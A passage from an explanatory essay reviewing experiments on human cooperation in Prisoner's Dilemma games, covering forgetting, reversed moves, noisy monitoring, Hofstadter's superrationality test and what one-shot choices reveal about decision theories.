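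Forgetful people may still be able to cooperate, because the result depends on which rules compete, and Stevens and colleagues didn't include any designed for players who know that they forget. Grim trigger also won most often when there were no errors, so forgetting didn't displace a population of tit-for-tat players. When the researchers tested which rules could resist invasion once everybody used them, contrite tit for tat did so at error rates up to 17 percent, though they warn that this figure comes from simulated payoffs. That range includes the error rate with 5 partners but not the rates with 10 or 15.

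The memory task may also have been harder than ordinary life in some ways, because friends don't act at random and people remember a betrayal better than a door held open. It may have been easier in others, because most people have far more than 15 acquaintances and may not see one of them for months. In *Social contact patterns can buffer costs of forgetting*, Stevens, Woike and colleagues (2018) later simulated players who met some partners much more often than others. According to *Cooperation*, a summary of that work by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, players who forgot the last round fell back on earlier ones. Forgetting still reduced cooperation, but by less in networks where players interacted mostly with a few partners.

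Forgetting might even help cooperation in some groups. *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* (2024) found that people cooperated more in larger groups and reciprocated less. The best of the six models it compared assumed that players' memories fade, with almost nothing left of a partner's choice after about ten trials. It worked without the assumption that larger groups make people kinder. One possible explanation is that a player who has forgotten a defection has no reason to retaliate. However, this model was only slightly better than the next best, so the evidence is suggestive.

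### When chosen moves are sometimes reversed

Fudenberg and colleagues tested how people deal with implementation errors. They recruited 384 participants at Harvard for repeated games in which each round had a 7 in 8 chance of being followed by another. After a player chose a move, the computer reversed it with a probability of 1/8 in most sessions, 1/16 in some and zero in others. Players knew when their own move had been reversed, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

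A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. When the benefit was 3 points, the only equilibrium was for both players always to defect, and participants cooperated in 32 percent of rounds. Larger benefits also allowed cooperative equilibria, and participants cooperated in 49 to 61 percent of rounds at the same error rate. These figures and those below come from the last four games of each session, when players had some experience.

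The table shows what happened at different error rates when cooperating gave the partner 8 points.

| | No reversals | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48 | 58 | 90 |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperating after retaliating | 19% | 47% | 32% |

A small amount of noise did not detectably reduce cooperation, because people became much more willing to overlook a defection. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident. At the higher error rate, cooperation fell and people were somewhat less patient with defections than at the lower one, which Fudenberg and colleagues found surprising.

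To find out which rules people were using, the researchers listed 20 and calculated which mixture best explained the moves, allowing for occasional lapses. The method can only find rules that are on the list, but it was accurate when they tested it on simulated players whose rules they knew. With 1 in 16 moves reversed, it assigned 24 percent of participants to tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and 42 percent to a version that retaliates only after three. Only 4 percent played ordinary tit for tat. With 1 in 8 moves reversed, tit for two tats was the most common cooperative rule, at 20 percent, but 23 percent of participants always defected.

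Against the actual mixture of players at the higher error rate, the more patient strategy, tit for two tats, would have averaged 29.7 points a game, compared with 29.0 for tit for tat and 21.0 for constant defection. The persistent defectors may never have discovered that they could score more, because many of them hardly ever tried cooperating. Patience wasn't just kindness, since participants who gave more money to a stranger when they had the chance at the end of each session weren't more likely to overlook a defection in the game.

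Evolutionary models had predicted that people would cope with errors by using a different rule, Pavlov. Fudenberg and colleagues chose the 8-point benefit partly because it makes Pavlov an equilibrium rule. They found no sign that anyone used it, and it would have averaged only 25.4 points. They suspect that people find it odd to start cooperating just after both players have defected.

Generous tit for tat, which forgives at random, looks much like a rule that waits for several defections before retaliating. A further analysis suggested that people's patience came mostly from waiting, not from random forgiveness. The list of rules didn't include contrite tit for tat, so the experiment doesn't show whether people accepted punishment for their own accidental defections, although they had the information needed to do so.

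Players who wait for a second defection before retaliating lose little to errors. Suppose that two players who both use tit for two tats have been cooperating under Axelrod's payoffs. An accidental defection lowers their combined score by 1 point, compared with 2 for contrite players, and a single misperceived move doesn't lower it at all because neither player reacts. But a partner can defect every other round without being punished, and so average 4 points a round instead of 3. If everyone used tit for two tats, somebody could gain by doing this, so the strategy isn't an equilibrium. Yet Fudenberg and colleagues found that hardly anyone alternated this way.

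Noise also made people use more memory. Rules that look back at most one round accounted for 76 percent of players in games without errors, but only 33 percent in games with them. Telling accidents from betrayals takes a longer record than tit for tat needs, but distracted players in the memory experiments seemed to keep a shorter one. Fudenberg and colleagues gave people one partner at a time and no second task, which probably made patience easier.

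FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016. It succeeded, with a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

### Seeing the wrong move

In the Harvard experiment, the move itself changed and both players saw the result. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette instead studied errors of perception in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2015). Their players always made the move they chose, but in two of the three conditions they saw a signal of the partner's move that was wrong 10 percent of the time. Each player's payoff depended on this signal, so players could not tell from their payoffs whether the signal was right.

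Under perfect monitoring, players saw the true moves. Under public monitoring, both players saw both signals, so each knew what the other had seen. Under private monitoring, each saw only the signal about the partner. After each round there was a 90 percent chance of another. The average payoffs were the same in all three conditions. The results below again come from the last games of each session.

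| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 68 | 72 |
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Share of players with patient rules | 33% | 48% | 51% |

Private monitoring should make cooperation much harder. If Bob appears to defect, Ann doesn't know whether he really did, and Bob doesn't know what she saw. If she believes he has been cooperating, she does better to ignore the signal, because retaliating would probably start a feud. But if everyone ignored such signals, defecting would go unpunished. In theory, players can solve this only by randomising in a finely balanced way. Yet people cooperated as often under private monitoring as when they saw every move correctly.

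One such solution has each player cooperate with probability p after seeing cooperation and with a lower probability q after seeing defection, where the gap makes the partner indifferent between the two moves. With the average payoffs in this experiment, defecting gains a player 8 points at once, and a partner's cooperation is worth 30.4. Defecting lowers the chance of a good signal by 0.8, and another round follows with probability 0.9. The player is therefore indifferent when

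8 = 0.9 × 0.8 × (p − q) × 30.4,

which gives a gap of about 0.37. Without errors the factor of 0.8 disappears and the gap is 0.29. The theory thus implies that players should react more strongly to what they see when it is less reliable. People did the reverse. The gap was 0.35 under perfect monitoring, 0.25 under public and 0.30 under private. This tells against one simple equilibrium, but not against every theory of play under private monitoring.

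The rules that players were estimated to follow varied with the kind of monitoring. Under perfect monitoring, the most common rules apart from constant defection were tit for tat and grim trigger. Under public monitoring, many players waited for two bad signals in a row and then punished twice. Under private monitoring, about a fifth kept a running score that rose with each good signal and fell with each bad one, within limits, and cooperated unless the score was negative. Keeping a score makes sense for a player who can't trust any single observation, and the rule needs only four states as a finite automaton. As in the Harvard experiment, Pavlov was never common.

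People find it much harder to cooperate when they can't connect a past move with a particular partner. Aoyagi and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which players in small groups met a randomly chosen partner in every round. In theory, they could have sustained cooperation if everyone who met a defector started defecting too, but they failed to. Players who kept the same partner cooperated far more.

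### One-shot cooperation between similar reasoners

In all these experiments, the partner could later retaliate or reward cooperation. Douglas Hofstadter removed that possibility in 1983, when he tested superrationality, his idea that people who know they reason alike should cooperate. For his column in *Scientific American*, he wrote to 20 friends and asked each to choose once, without consulting the others, whether to cooperate or defect. That choice would apply in a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other 19, with Axelrod's payoffs in dollars.

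Fourteen of the 20 players defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43, and each cooperator earned 5 × $3 = $15. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Hofstadter had hoped his friends would see this and was disappointed.

With these payoffs, somebody who treats the chance that both players' moves will match as a reason for choosing should cooperate if that chance is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Two players picked at random from the 20 made the same move in 56 percent of cases. But this figure is weak evidence about players who think alike. In any single group with a split vote, a cooperator meets slightly fewer cooperators than a defector does, because nobody plays against themselves. A proper test of Hofstadter's idea would pair people by how similarly they reason and check whether those pairs match more often than others. His experiment does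 show that being clever and having a friend in common isn't enough to make people reach the same answer.

Players might also cooperate selectively if they could predict what a stranger would do. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Strangers talked in groups of three for about half an hour. Each then chose whether to cooperate or defect with each of the other two, and predicted what each of them would choose. Predictions of defection were right more than half the time, which is better than chance because only about a quarter of the moves were defections.

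Predicting better than chance after a conversation is still much less reliable than reading source code. In the earlier worked example, trusting a defector does twice as much harm as rejecting a cooperator, so a conditional cooperator mainly needs to know how many defectors will pass as cooperators. A person can beat chance by spotting a few obvious defectors and still be fooled by most of the others. The conversation may have changed what people did as well as what they could predict, since it is harder to defect on someone you have just got to know.

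### What people's choices can reveal about decision theories

Neither Axelrod's contests nor people's choices in repeated games can show which decision theory a player follows, and one-shot choices aren't much better. Hofstadter's 14 defectors may have reasoned causally, but an evidential or timeless agent would also have defected if it thought the others reasoned differently. The six cooperators may have agreed with Hofstadter about rationality, or may have just wanted to be decent to his other friends.

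Experimenters can measure whether people meet the conditions under which a theory's advice would work, for example by recording how often they remember a partner's move or recognise a defector. Theorists who disagree about Newcomb's problem can accept the same error rates. Even if experimenters could directly observe which theory a player follows, a theory's popularity wouldn't make it correct.

An experiment can also rule out mistakes that come from misreading the opponent's rule. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) gave people something close to the tournament's access to code by having them play a robot that they knew used grim trigger. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperating with such a robot is the better choice if the chance of another round is above 1/2, and defecting is better if it is below. Duffy and colleagues varied this chance, so they could separate people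 who chose the best course from those who leaned towards cooperation or defection whatever the odds.
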